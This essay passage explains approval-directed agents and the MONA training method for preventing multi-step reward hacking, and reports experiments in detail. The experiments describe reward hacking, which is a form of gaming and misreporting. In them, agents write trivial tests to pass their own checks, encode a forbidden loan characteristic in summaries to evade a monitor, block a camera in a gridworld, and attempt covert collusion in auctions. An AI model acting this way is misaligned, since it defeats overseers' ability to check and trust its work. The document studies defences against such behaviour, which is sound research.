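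Christiano's reply is strongest for actions that anyone would recognize as terrible. It is weaker for a step like inviting a contractor to a shared folder, because an almost correct model of Hugh could easily predict that he would approve.

### The bridge example

An approval-directed agent's behaviour also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In an example from *Approval directed agents*, Arthur has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will.

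Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, and that the alternative is a detour. If the bridge is sound, crossing gets 1 and the detour gets 0. If the bridge is going to collapse, the ratings are the other way round. Arthur doesn't know which case it is in, so its expected ratings are

crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

detour: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

and it drives onto the bridge. Hugh's ratings are correct in both cases, but they treat a wasted half-hour and a fatal crash as equally bad.

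One of Christiano's remedies is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a crossing that ends in the river and 0.999 to the detour. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but that is now lower than the detour's rating, so Arthur takes the detour.

With a 1% risk of a crash, the agent takes the detour only if the detour's rating is above 0.99, so a rating of 0.95 would not have been enough. For the rating to be that high, Hugh has to treat the crash as more than 100 times as bad as the delay. Few people who rate actions on a scale from 0 to 1 would think about the difference between 0.95 and 0.999, but it matters a great deal over a long task because the small risks add up.

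The other remedy is for Hugh to rate the decision by what Arthur knew at the time. Crossing then gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. This doesn't require fine judgements about numbers, but Hugh has to find out what Arthur knew. Christiano recommends both remedies together.

### Whether highly rated steps make an approved whole

Christiano claims that if Hugh is coherent and an agent takes individual steps he rates highly, Hugh would approve of the agent's overall behavior. He compares this with an agent that maximizes some quantity X by taking steps that maximize X. He makes this claim while discussing Arthur's internal decisions, such as which calculation to run next. He doesn't define "coherent" or prove the claim, but if the reasoning is sound, it should also apply to commands and emails.

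The comparison with X works only if the agent chooses each step for its effect on the final amount of X. A chess player who always captures the most valuable piece available can easily lose the game.

The claim can be proved for Hugh under similar conditions: he rates each step by how good he expects the finished run to be, assuming that Arthur will keep following his ratings, and his expectations are as accurate as the available information allows. At the last step, the action he rates highest then has the best expected result. His ratings at the step before already take that choice into account, so the highest-rated action there is also the best available. The same reasoning works back to the first step, so by Hugh's own standard, no other way of choosing steps would have had a better expected result.

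These conditions are demanding. Hugh has to forecast, as did the approver who needed to know whether a safe continuation existed. He also has to apply the same standard throughout the run, which takes more than transitive preferences at any one moment. Suppose a company's files are worth 10 to him on a new server, 6 on the old one, and nothing if half are on each. On Monday he rates "start the move" highly because he expects to finish it. By Tuesday he is nervous about the disruption and rates "stop here" highest. Both ratings are sincere, but they leave the files split between the two servers, which is the worst of the three results.

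Christiano suggests letting different instances of the imagined Hugh communicate, so that they can keep track of Arthur's thinking as it develops. In this example, Monday's Hugh could leave a note that the move is worthless unless somebody completes it, but Tuesday's Hugh would still have to act on it.

Even if every condition holds, the best expected result may not be acceptable. Arthur always selects an action, even when Hugh would rate every option poorly, whereas a gate can reject every proposal. The designers therefore have to ensure the options always include something harmless, such as doing nothing or consulting the real Hugh. Christiano wants Hugh to approve of being consulted, and in high-stakes settings he would have Arthur sometimes consult Hugh even when it has correctly predicted the answer.

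The claim also leaves open whether Hugh would approve of the whole if he saw it. Christiano accepts that an agent built from many small approved decisions may make larger decisions that are too subtle for Hugh to understand. He considers this an advantage because it lets the agent exceed Hugh's abilities. But Hugh then can't confirm the result by looking at it, so his confidence in the whole has to come from his ratings of the parts and from the claim that approved parts produce an acceptable whole. In a later discussion of the essay, Christiano said his largest concern was that approval-directed behaviour might emerge less reliably from approval-directed parts than goal-directed behaviour does from goal-directed parts.

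### Searching for high ratings

An overseer's approval is a proxy for good consequences, and the two are most likely to differ for extreme actions. Christiano raises this objection himself in *In defense of maximization*, also on Arbital. He imagines a system that takes most of its actions without human involvement. An overseer reviews a small fraction of them beforehand, and the system always picks the action that would get the highest approval if it were reviewed.

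The highest-rated action might then be one the overseer misunderstands, or one that comes with an argument that exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely displaying the action could take over the overseer's computer and with it the approval signal.

Random error alone can cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose some actions are equally good, but each of Hugh's ratings has a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the top-rated action is overrated by about 1.5 points when there are 10 to choose from, 3.2 when there are 1,000, and 4.9 when there are a million. A more thorough search therefore tends to select a more overrated action, which is dangerous if some of the actions Hugh overrates are harmful.

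Christiano replies that the overseer rates actions instead of outcomes, which leaves less room to satisfy the criteria in a perverse way. He adds that other AI systems of similar ability can point out misunderstandings and the strongest objections to a proposed action. Slightly weaker systems can also look for flaws in the approval process before anyone uses it, which matters most for flaws that would do irreversible damage the first time they occurred.

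Christiano also wants the agent's internal decisions to follow approval where possible. To exploit an error in the overseer Hugh's ratings on purpose, the agent Arthur would first have to search for actions that Hugh misjudges, and Hugh would rate that search poorly. Approval can't guide every internal step, because a computer can't predict what Hugh would think before moving each number from one place to another. Christiano expects the routines that run without this guidance to be weaker than the overseer, which would make any manipulation by them easier to handle.

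These replies mainly concern deliberate exploitation. If Arthur compares options in good faith and picks the one that looks best, Hugh would not reject any step in its reasoning, but the choice would still favour options that Hugh overrates through random error. Christiano thinks the safeguards are plausibly sufficient, though he would be more comfortable with systems that don't apply their ingenuity to exploiting their users. According to *Abstract approval-direction*, some safety researchers consider the incentive to distort the overseer's judgement a reason to reject the approach.

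### Single actions and whole sequences

Christiano's first reply depends on what the agent searches over. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* considers an unconstrained search through all possible future worlds for one that meets a set of human criteria. Unless the criteria are perfect, this search will eventually find terrible worlds that meet them, and these worlds will look attractive to anyone who inspects them.

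If each of 20 steps has ten possible actions, Arthur compares ten at a time, while a search over complete sequences would have 10²⁰ to choose from. Some of those sequences might use the first 19 steps to put Hugh in a state where he approves of the 20th. Because Arthur chooses one action at a time, Arthur has no reason to take the early steps of such a sequence unless Hugh already rates them highly.

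A single action can be large, such as a script with forty commands or a long, persuasive message. Christiano has suggested making actions too small to contain an entire plan for seizing control. Smaller actions are harder to abuse individually, but Hugh learns less from each one about where the work is heading. An agent that makes one purchase per action can't hide a whole scheme in a single purchase, but it can still exceed the budget if Hugh loses track of the total.

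Searching over single actions therefore prevents the agent from selecting a bad sequence as a whole. The agent can still reach such a sequence one step at a time if Hugh fails to foresee the steps' combined effect.

### When the agent knows more than the overseer

In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that to evaluate an agent's action well enough to guide it, an overseer needs to know everything the agent knows "and nothing more". Suppose an agent has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the agent's evidence and time to think.

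This is a much smaller task than evaluating the whole future, but if Hugh falls short of it, the agent may not use what it knows. For example, if the agent has seen a delivery note that makes box B 90% likely and Hugh hasn't, he rates both boxes equally, so an agent that follows his ratings has no reason to prefer box B.

An overseer has difficulty judging an agent that has considered things the overseer hasn't. Researchers call this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that it can arise even when the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. Suppose an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and hands over only part of its answer. The overseer may be able to find a different solution, but that doesn't show whether the agent's partial answer belongs to any complete solution.

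In another example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages but can't tell which pictures contain one. The overseer must then give all the pictures the same rating, so the ratings give the agent no reason to leave the messages out.

A commenter on the page points out that the agent that solved the Sudoku can prove its fragment is good by showing the rest of the solution, and an overseer can easily reward it for doing so. For the cat pictures, there may be a short proof that a picture is bad but none that it is good, so the commenter asks how an overseer can get the agent to give the arguments against a picture. Approving a step in a long task is often like judging the cat pictures. An agent can show that a new folder is useful, but it can't show in a few lines that nothing it does later will lead to a leak through the folder.

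One attempted solution is to let the overseer see the agent's thought process, which requires understanding how the agent works internally. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes also rewarding the agent for varying its answers, so that it can't settle on one bad answer that looks good. This helps if bad answers are rare among those that look good. A reply to the proposal points out that they may be common, because a plan with a subtle bug in one step can leave a lot of freedom in the others. Suppose only one 20-step plan works, but a bug in one step lets the agent do each of the other 19 in either of two ways. Then there are 524,288 plans with that bug and only one plan that works.

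Christiano's wider research programme also trains the agent to explain itself. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* compares this to a tax audit. The agent must answer questions about its reasons in any amount of detail, and the overseer thoroughly examines a random selection of the answers and punishes any that seem subversive. The FAQ adds that the explanations must accurately reflect the agent's thinking. An agent that has learned to give convincing explanations would also do well in many audits, so a good record doesn't show that its explanations are accurate.

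The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked on a more direct test, a tool to determine whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". ARC's research overview lists this as an optional ingredient and describes what it could achieve if the parts work as hoped.

### Strengthening the overseer

If the overseer has to know what the agent knows, one option is to give the imagined Hugh more time to think. Christiano is wary of giving him too much, because someone who thinks about a question for a very long time might change their priorities or become convinced that they are living in a simulation. He considers "what I would say after a few hours" much safer because it stays close to ordinary life.

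Christiano puts more weight on help from other AI systems. In amplification, Hugh, the human overseer, judges an action together with AI assistants, each of which can work on part of the question. Developers then train a new agent on the team's judgements, and copies of that agent become Hugh's assistants in the next round. The overseer and the agent are supposed to improve together. Christiano writes on Arbital that it seems fine for a person to take a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI makes in seconds.

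Suppose Arthur proposes a change of 5,000 lines to a company's software, and Hugh has 50 assistants read 100 lines each. If code in the third part writes customer data to a file and code in the 41st sends that data outside the company, every assistant may truthfully report that its own part looks fine. To catch the problem, Hugh or one of his assistants has to think to ask where the data goes. Amplification can supply a lot of careful reading, but it also relies on the separate judgements combining into a sound one.

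*In defense of maximization* mentions a version in which the overseer moderates a debate between two agents with different proposals. In the software example, the opposing agent would do well by finding the path that the data takes and showing Hugh both ends. Debate offers an answer to the commenter's question about negative arguments, because it rewards one agent for finding what is wrong with the other's proposal.

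The method works only if the opponent can find the flaw and Hugh can recognize it. If nobody can extract a message hidden in a cat picture, the debate will not reveal it. A flaw that depends on future steps is also hard to demonstrate, since the opponent can only predict what Arthur will do next, and Hugh has to decide whether to believe the prediction.

Training an agent on ratings also has a practical limit, because someone has to carry out the deliberation that produces them. Christiano expects this deliberation to consist of relatively short exchanges between people and AI systems, lasting perhaps a week. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he calls it a big open question whether such exchanges can inform people well enough to evaluate the agent's decisions.

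### Whether anyone can build one

Christiano ends the 2014 essay with three main concerns. An approval-directed agent might be less useful than a goal-directed one unless its overseer is extremely powerful. Examples alone might not be enough to define approval. And it might be unrealistic to build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He was cautiously optimistic about the first two and thought the last was probably the most important to investigate.

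People may be a partial example of approval-directed motivation. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, the training scheme built on amplification) describes someone who takes pride in being honest. This person feels good as soon as they think of themselves as honest, whatever the honesty later leads to. But a comment on the essay objects that if approval makes people less capable in the same way that it might make an AI less capable, the human example doesn't show that this loss of capability can be avoided.

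In the original essay, Christiano was pessimistic about building such an agent by searching through possible agents as black boxes and keeping those that behave well in tests. He pointed out that approval data is scarce and that such a search gives little control over what happens inside the agent. He also warned that an agent that earns high approval in tests may not seek approval elsewhere, just as humans don't reliably pursue reproductive success even though evolution selected them for it.

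He later added a note withdrawing that section's conclusions. By then he thought developers could probably make approval-directed agents with powerful black-box search or with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in many small steps to improve its score. His priority had become making this work or understanding exactly what prevents it.

The change of mind matters because developers train today's agents with gradient descent. But the note doesn't explain how to address the warning about behaviour outside the tests. An agent trained on thousands of Hugh's ratings may have learned to predict his approval and act on that prediction, as Arthur does, or it may have learned another aim that earned the same ratings during training.

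## Training an agent to optimise only its current step

Arthur predicts Hugh's approval before each action, whereas MONA uses approval as a training signal and reinforces each step only for the reward that step received. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to guard against plans that an overseer might not recognize as bad even while watching them happen.

### How later rewards reinforce earlier steps

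Suppose a company trains an agent to cut its electricity bill. Each practice attempt has two steps, and the reward for each step is the number of percentage points it takes off the bill for the company's main account. The agent could open a second account with the supplier and then move half the meters to it. The main account's bill would fall by 50%, but the company would use as much electricity as before.

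This is a multi-step reward hack, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and has at least two steps that are each necessary for that reward but not sufficient alone. Opening the account saves nothing by itself, and the agent can't move meters to the account until it has been opened.

Early in training, the agent tries all sorts of actions, and in a few attempts it happens to open an account and then move meters to it. Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts later rewards, so opening the account gets credit for the 50 points. The agent then opens accounts more often, which gives it more chances to learn that moving meters is rewarded. It doesn't have to understand why the account is useful, and an overseer who saw it open one might find nothing wrong.

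Rating every step doesn't prevent this if the training still adds up the ratings. An overseer who finds the second account a little odd might take off a point or two, but the sequence would still earn far more than any honest one. In all three of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, agents under ordinary training received feedback on each step and still learned to hack.

### Rewarding only the present step

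Under MONA, the policy should choose, in situation s_i, the action a with the highest value of

r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)

The first term, r^I, is the instantaneous reward, which the action earns at once. The second, r^A, is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Neither term includes the rewards that later steps actually earn, as if the discount γ in the ordinary formula were zero.

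The table uses invented numbers to show how this works for the first step in the electricity example. The approval is the overseer's forecast of what the second step will save.

| First step | Reward now | Reward the second step can bring | Overseer's approval | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the heating timer | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Install sensors to find waste | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
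| Open a second account | 0 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 2 |

Ordinary training favours the second account. An agent trained on the instantaneous reward alone would adjust the timer, because no other option gives an immediate reward. MONA favours the sensors, because the overseer expects them to be useful later. She underrates them slightly but still rates them highest. She doesn't need to know about the trick with the meters, because she already gives the second account a low rating for having no particular use that she can see.

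MONA removes the agent's incentive to open the account, but not its incentive to move the meters once an account exists. If the company already has two accounts, moving half of the meters earns 50 points in a single step, so MONA reinforces it like any other action with a high reward.

The developers let the agent complete whole attempts, split the record of each attempt into single steps, and train on each step as if it were a complete task. They can therefore compare MONA with ordinary training using the same agent, tasks and ratings. Knox and Stone (2012) had already shown that a system can learn from human feedback by optimising only the immediate feedback, though they weren't studying reward hacking.

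### What the agent still has a reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state the effect on incentives as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive on some part of the diagram if it could score higher by setting that part directly. In a diagram with a single decision, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that part, to a reward that counts for the decision.

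Under ordinary training, every later reward counts. From the action a_i there is a path

a_i → s_i → s_{i+1} → … → s_j → r_j

for every later step j, where s_i now includes the immediate effect of the action. The agent therefore has a control incentive on every situation from s_i to s_T and every reward from r_i to r_T.

Under MONA, only the two rewards for the present step count, so the only paths are

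a_i → s_i → r_i^I and a_i → s_i → r_i^A

It follows (Theorem 3.1) that a MONA agent's control incentives at step i cover only the present situation and the two rewards for that step. The agent has no such incentive on anything that comes later.

An agent trained this way gains nothing now from making the overseer easier to fool later. But it can still gain by fooling her now, because its reward for the current step includes her approval, r_i^A. If the agent described the second account as a convenient way to compare tariffs, she might rate that option above the sensors. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make a rater think an action will lead to good results.

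The theorem also requires the overseer to rate the present step without seeing how things turn out, because the diagram has no arrow from later events back to the approval for that step. And the theorem covers only what the training rewards, so the trained agent may still plan ahead for reasons of its own.

### Tests that were too easy

In the first of the three experiments, an agent wrote the tests for its own work. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and the tasks were simple programming problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output that a correct program should give. In the second step, it wrote the program.

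Another copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but it wasn't told to check how well they covered the problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already good at such problems, so to leave room for training to improve it, Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this affected the learning in subtle ways.

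The experiment used ten random seeds for each training method. After about 500 training steps, the agents under ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a problem that asked for a program to sort a list of numbers, one of these agents tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

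MONA earned less of the reward measured in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests that the agents hadn't written. Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, so MONA's advantage wasn't due to a failure to discover it.

It is less clear why the MONA agents wrote good tests. If the grader had rewarded only correctness, ten copies of an easy test would have scored as well as ten varied ones, and perhaps better, since an easy test is harder to get wrong. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, discussed this in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. Lindner thought the grader probably slightly favoured fuller tests despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA agents avoided trivial ones. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

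Lindner defended the set-up as a fair model of a human overseer, who might not be able to judge a set of tests properly but would find ten identical tests strange. He also pointed out that both training methods used the same grader. That makes the comparison between them fair, because they differed only in whether the program's reward reached the step that wrote the tests. But the result depends on the overseer at least slightly preferring the good option. If she has no preference, MONA gives the agent no incentive to choose one option over the other, and its choice depends on the tendencies it had before training.

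### Loan decisions and hidden information

In the second experiment, the same kind of model decided on invented loan applications. It summarised each application, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only that summary. Each application mentioned a personal characteristic that the agent wasn't supposed to use. Farquhar and colleagues generated the data so that this characteristic predicted the rewarded decision every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor, also a language model, read the summary and took off points for any reference to the characteristic.

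A decision earned 1 if it matched the data and −1 if it didn't. An agent that used only the finances could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over five seeds, the MONA agents came close to that limit, and the ordinarily trained agents exceeded it. The monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 for both groups, on a scale that went up to 1.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether the characteristic caused the decisions by changing only that characteristic in each application. The MONA agents were unaffected, but the performance of the ordinarily trained agents fell sharply. They had learned to convey the characteristic through the wording of a summary that never mentioned it.

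One run produced evidence that the monitor did not teach the agent to hide the information. The team had reversed the monitor's score by mistake and so rewarded the agent for mentioning the characteristic. The agent still conveyed it indirectly instead of mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention it before training.

They also tested how much the hack depended on coordination between the two steps by having an untrained copy of the model make the decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, the copy could exploit the summaries about as well as the agent could, so the hack needed little coordination. Later, the agent did considerably better than the copy because it had learned to interpret its own summaries.

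MONA still rewards the decision step for picking up any trace of the characteristic that a summary happens to contain. When Filan asked why this hadn't happened, Lindner guessed that the training wasn't strong enough or the model wasn't good enough at decoding. He thought it might happen with harder optimization, but considered it less likely for information more complex than a single yes-or-no fact.

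The MONA agents' summaries were also good partly because of the task. The first step's reward did not encourage the agents to include the applicant's finances, but Lindner explained that the applications were short and the summaries had no length limit, so the agent could repeat everything relevant. He expected MONA to do worse with long applications and short summaries unless the overseer also rated how useful each summary would be for the decision.

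### Blocking the camera

The language-model tasks had only two steps, because longer ones were hard to train. For longer sequences, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a simulated world in which an agent pushes two boxes around a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. An attempt lasts at most 50 moves and ends early if a camera detects a box going into the hole. The designers want only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can get both in and earn almost twice as much.

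To set the approval, the team calculated a policy that puts exactly one box in the hole, then rated each step by how well that policy would do from there. Blocking the camera doesn't help a policy that stops after one box, so it received no extra approval.

In the main version, the researchers calculated the best behaviour directly for different optimisation horizons, the number of steps whose rewards count. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack needed few moves and then from others.

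The team also added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it still did so without hacking over a range of horizons. Lindner told Filan that this range was fairly wide, something like 5 to 15 steps, and that he had expected noise to do more damage. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

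Random errors are a mild test, because they rarely favour the exact moves that lead to a hack. Lindner considers systematic errors a bigger worry. If an overseer always underestimates what a blocked camera makes possible, averaging over many ratings won't correct the mistake.

The team also trained a neural network on the same task. On average over ten trials of each method, the agent ended up blocking the camera under ordinary training and putting a single box in the hole under MONA. The team then applied MONA to an agent that always hacked, and the agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as it had taken to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. Because this agent knew the hack from the start, the result suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from discovering hacks.

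### Approval that depends on outcomes

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy known to behave well. An overseer in a new situation has no such policy, so she might want to see what a step leads to before she rates it. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, an untrained copy of the model made the decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

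The hacking came back because summaries that conveyed the forbidden characteristic got more approval for leading the copy to decisions that earned more. The agent gained nothing by coordinating with its own later steps, but it learned to influence the copy instead. In the diagram, making approval depend on a simulated future created a path from the action through that future to a reward that counts.

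The same thing can happen when an overseer is very good at forecasting. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward that the best policy would collect, MONA finds a policy that is optimal by that reward. They take this to prove that MONA can in principle be as capable as ordinary training. But in the electricity example, the best policy by the company's reward moves the meters. An overseer who forecast that reward perfectly would give opening the second account an approval of 50, and MONA would reinforce opening it.

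Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to arrive at the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The list is easier to follow if we apply it to the agent that opens a second electricity account:

1. The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself after this step, and approves the step if it would help her. She has no use for a second account. This is one of the safest options, but it limits the agent to plans that she could carry out.
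2. She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without watching what it does. She can now approve of plans she couldn't carry out, provided she sees why they would help. Farquhar and colleagues expect this often to be the right choice, and they used it in the coding and loan experiments.
3. She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team. Traders who realize that the main bill is about to halve may bet accordingly without telling her how it will happen.
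4. She finishes the task herself, in an accurate simulation or in reality, and bases the approval on her result. If the new account comes with a form that suggests moving some meters, she may fill it in and complete the hack without realizing it.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and she bases the approval on the result. The agent moves the meters, so the account gets a high rating. The only hacks this prevents are those that depend on something the simulation lacks.
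6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and she calculates the approval from the rewards just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. MONA is then the same as ordinary training.

The loan experiment with the untrained copy shows how the fourth method can fail. The copy played the overseer who finishes the task without noticing what the summary is steering her towards.

Filan said this kind of failure happens when the overseer can tell that a step will lead to a good-looking result but can't tell how the agent will achieve it. She wouldn't approve the step if she had no idea that it would lead to a high reward, or if she also saw that the agent would get the reward by cheating. Lindner agreed that a prediction market could let her foresee the result without the method, but he thought this unlikely for someone who simply thinks a plan through.

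Filan then suggested a case that doesn't involve a market, in which the agent hires a consultant and promises a bonus for every percentage point cut from the main bill. The overseer can be confident that the bill will fall, because the consultant has a strong incentive to lower it, but she doesn't know what the consultant will do. Lindner replied that an overseer who approves of this has let the outcome influence her approval, and he had no general method for avoiding it. Delegating work is ordinary for an agent, so this problem is likely to come up often.

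An overseer who doesn't see outcomes may find it harder to notice when someone is merely telling her what she wants to hear. For this reason, Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed showing raters the simulated consequences of an AI system's advice. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safer to rely on foresight and look for other remedies for flattery, because judging in hindsight can bring back hacks that take several steps.

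### A replication and a first test of learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) checked the gridworld results and tried approval from a less privileged source. Heath confirmed the original contrast using data the DeepMind team had released, rather than new training runs. Agents under ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With ideal approval, MONA agents hacked in 0.0% and did the intended task in 99.9%.

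In the new part, Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned one, using two simple classifiers trained on example steps. One predicted whether a step would end in the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it would end in a hack. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. With the best version, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases.

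The absence of hacking means little here, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that hardly ever gets a box into the hole has few opportunities to hack. The sweeps were small pilots of 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might have learned the task or started to hack.

One of the learned approver's classifiers was also trained on examples of the hack, an advantage many overseers would lack. MONA is meant to work when nobody can supply such examples. A stronger test would train the approver only on what an overseer could recognize, and then train the agent until it becomes competent.

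### How large a step should be

MONA does not discourage hacks that fit into a single step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed every test input and returned the matching answer. This takes only one step and passes all the tests without solving the problem. The separate penalty for long programs discouraged it.

Farquhar and colleagues think hacks of this kind are easier to deal with because they expect a single step to be easier to judge than a chain of steps. A long chain can also lead gradually into situations that nobody understands, where the overseer has to rely on the measured reward. They present this as a practical argument, and it works only if the steps are small enough.

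They therefore advise keeping each step safely shorter than the shortest one in which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous. That limit might be long for a weak agent, but it could be short and hard to determine for a very capable one. Lindner described the same rule as choosing the longest step in which the model can't cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people can't recover from. To find the limit, he would work out how a model could do harm in a given time and test how well the overseers judge steps of different lengths.

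If an agent runs forty commands as a single script, MONA reinforces the script as a whole. Running them one at a time removes the agent's incentive to use the first command to set up a hack in the last one, but the overseer then has to predict how each command will fit with commands the agent hasn't written yet.

Smaller steps also don't help if she loses track of the total, as with the $450 purchases of office equipment. No purchase sets up a later one, so there is no bad incentive for MONA to remove, and it reinforces every purchase she approves.

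Developers can also keep the steps as they are and count rewards from a few later steps, up to a chosen horizon. Those rewards count almost fully, and the overseer's approval replaces any rewards after the horizon. In the gridworld, counting later rewards made the agent more competent but also more likely to hack. Longer horizons were safe when the hack needed more boxes to block the camera. An overseer who doesn't know about a hack can't know how many steps it needs, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a cautious estimate.

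A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. Suppose an agent must choose between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. If it looks one step ahead, it takes the first path and gets 91 in total. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and gets −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example of this kind to show why they can't prove that a short horizon rules out a given class of hacks. An agent might take a step that sets up a hack because that step happens to look best at the time, and then be close enough to carry out the hack even with a short horizon.

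Lindner's team thinks an agent is much less likely to find a damaging plan by accident than by optimising for one. Proving this would require an assumption about how often bad plans look good at the start, and Lindner told Filan that the team hadn't found a set of assumptions it was happy with.

### What MONA gives up

An agent that learns only strategies its overseer can foresee will miss brilliant ones that nobody foresees. Farquhar and colleagues write that MONA would have had difficulty producing AlphaGo's 37th move, if it could have produced it at all. In their three experiments, MONA did better than ordinary training by the designers' intended standard, but they had built each task so that the measured reward was misleading. Where the measured reward is accurate, ordinary training should do at least as well as MONA and may do much better.

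The agent may lose less performance than the example of AlphaGo suggests, because the overseer only has to recognize a good step. Filan, who follows computer Go, pointed out that Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously as soon as they saw it, even though they wouldn't have played it. Lindner thought it plausible that a group of experts who debated the move at length would have approved of it. Similarly, he said, he can often recognize that a student's research proposal is excellent even though he couldn't have come up with it himself.

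A theorem in the paper supports part of this. If the approval for each step equals what an expert would go on to earn from that point, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. This is because the agent can always take the expert's action, and it takes a different one only when the expert would earn more by continuing from there. The theorem doesn't establish how much better than the expert the agent will be. Filan proposed measuring this by training a Go program with approval based on a good amateur's judgement and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

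MONA simplifies part of the training, since rewards don't have to travel back through a long sequence of steps, but Lindner expects the approval ratings to cost more than this saves. However, he reported that in some experiments the MONA agents learned more from the same amount of practice, because they quickly found good first steps and explored from there.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm, and that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They advised improving the monitoring first. They wrote this before OpenAI's model worked around a scanner during a long task. It is also harder to call the stakes low for agents that run for days inside a company's systems.

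Even in 2025 they made an exception for cases where a developer can't tolerate even a few disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the training removes only the bad behaviour the monitor can detect and the rest survives.

Chatbot developers typically have people rate single responses and optimize one response at a time, which Lindner called "kind of MONA already". But a chatbot's answer is usually a complete piece of work, while an agent might spend a day on a research task. Lindner imagined letting such an agent work for perhaps an hour and then rating whether its approach looked good.

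The team had hoped to test MONA in more realistic settings but didn't manage to. In one attempt, two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding information in the size of their bids, but eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training produced no lasting hack, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented one.

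## Does short-horizon training stop long-horizon plans?

Under MONA, training never rewards an agent for completing a long plan, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained agent won't make long plans. A temp who is paid by the day may be saving for a house, even though her pay today doesn't depend on what happens next year. Researchers therefore distinguish myopic training from myopic thinking, in which an agent doesn't choose its actions for their long-term consequences.

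Training selects for behaviour, and different aims can lead to the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

Myopic training can even favour agents that are good at planning. In the electricity example, the agent did best under MONA by installing sensors, because the overseer expected them to be useful later. An agent that can predict such benefits is better at finding actions the overseer will rate highly. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in 2020 as part of a wider case against relying on myopic training.

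### Turning approval into reward

Ngo pointed out that any approval function can be converted into an ordinary reward that makes the same behaviour optimal. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. The converted reward is

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′)

where the last term is the highest approval available at the next step, discounted by γ. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which γ is 0.9 and an agent has to write a report but lacks some of the figures.

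| Situation | Action | Approval M | Highest approval at the next step | Reward R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures missing | Ask for them | 9 | 10 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Figures missing | Guess them | 6 | 5 | 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 |
| Real figures in hand | Finish the report | 10 | none | 10 |
| Guessed figures in hand | Finish the report | 5 | none | 5 |

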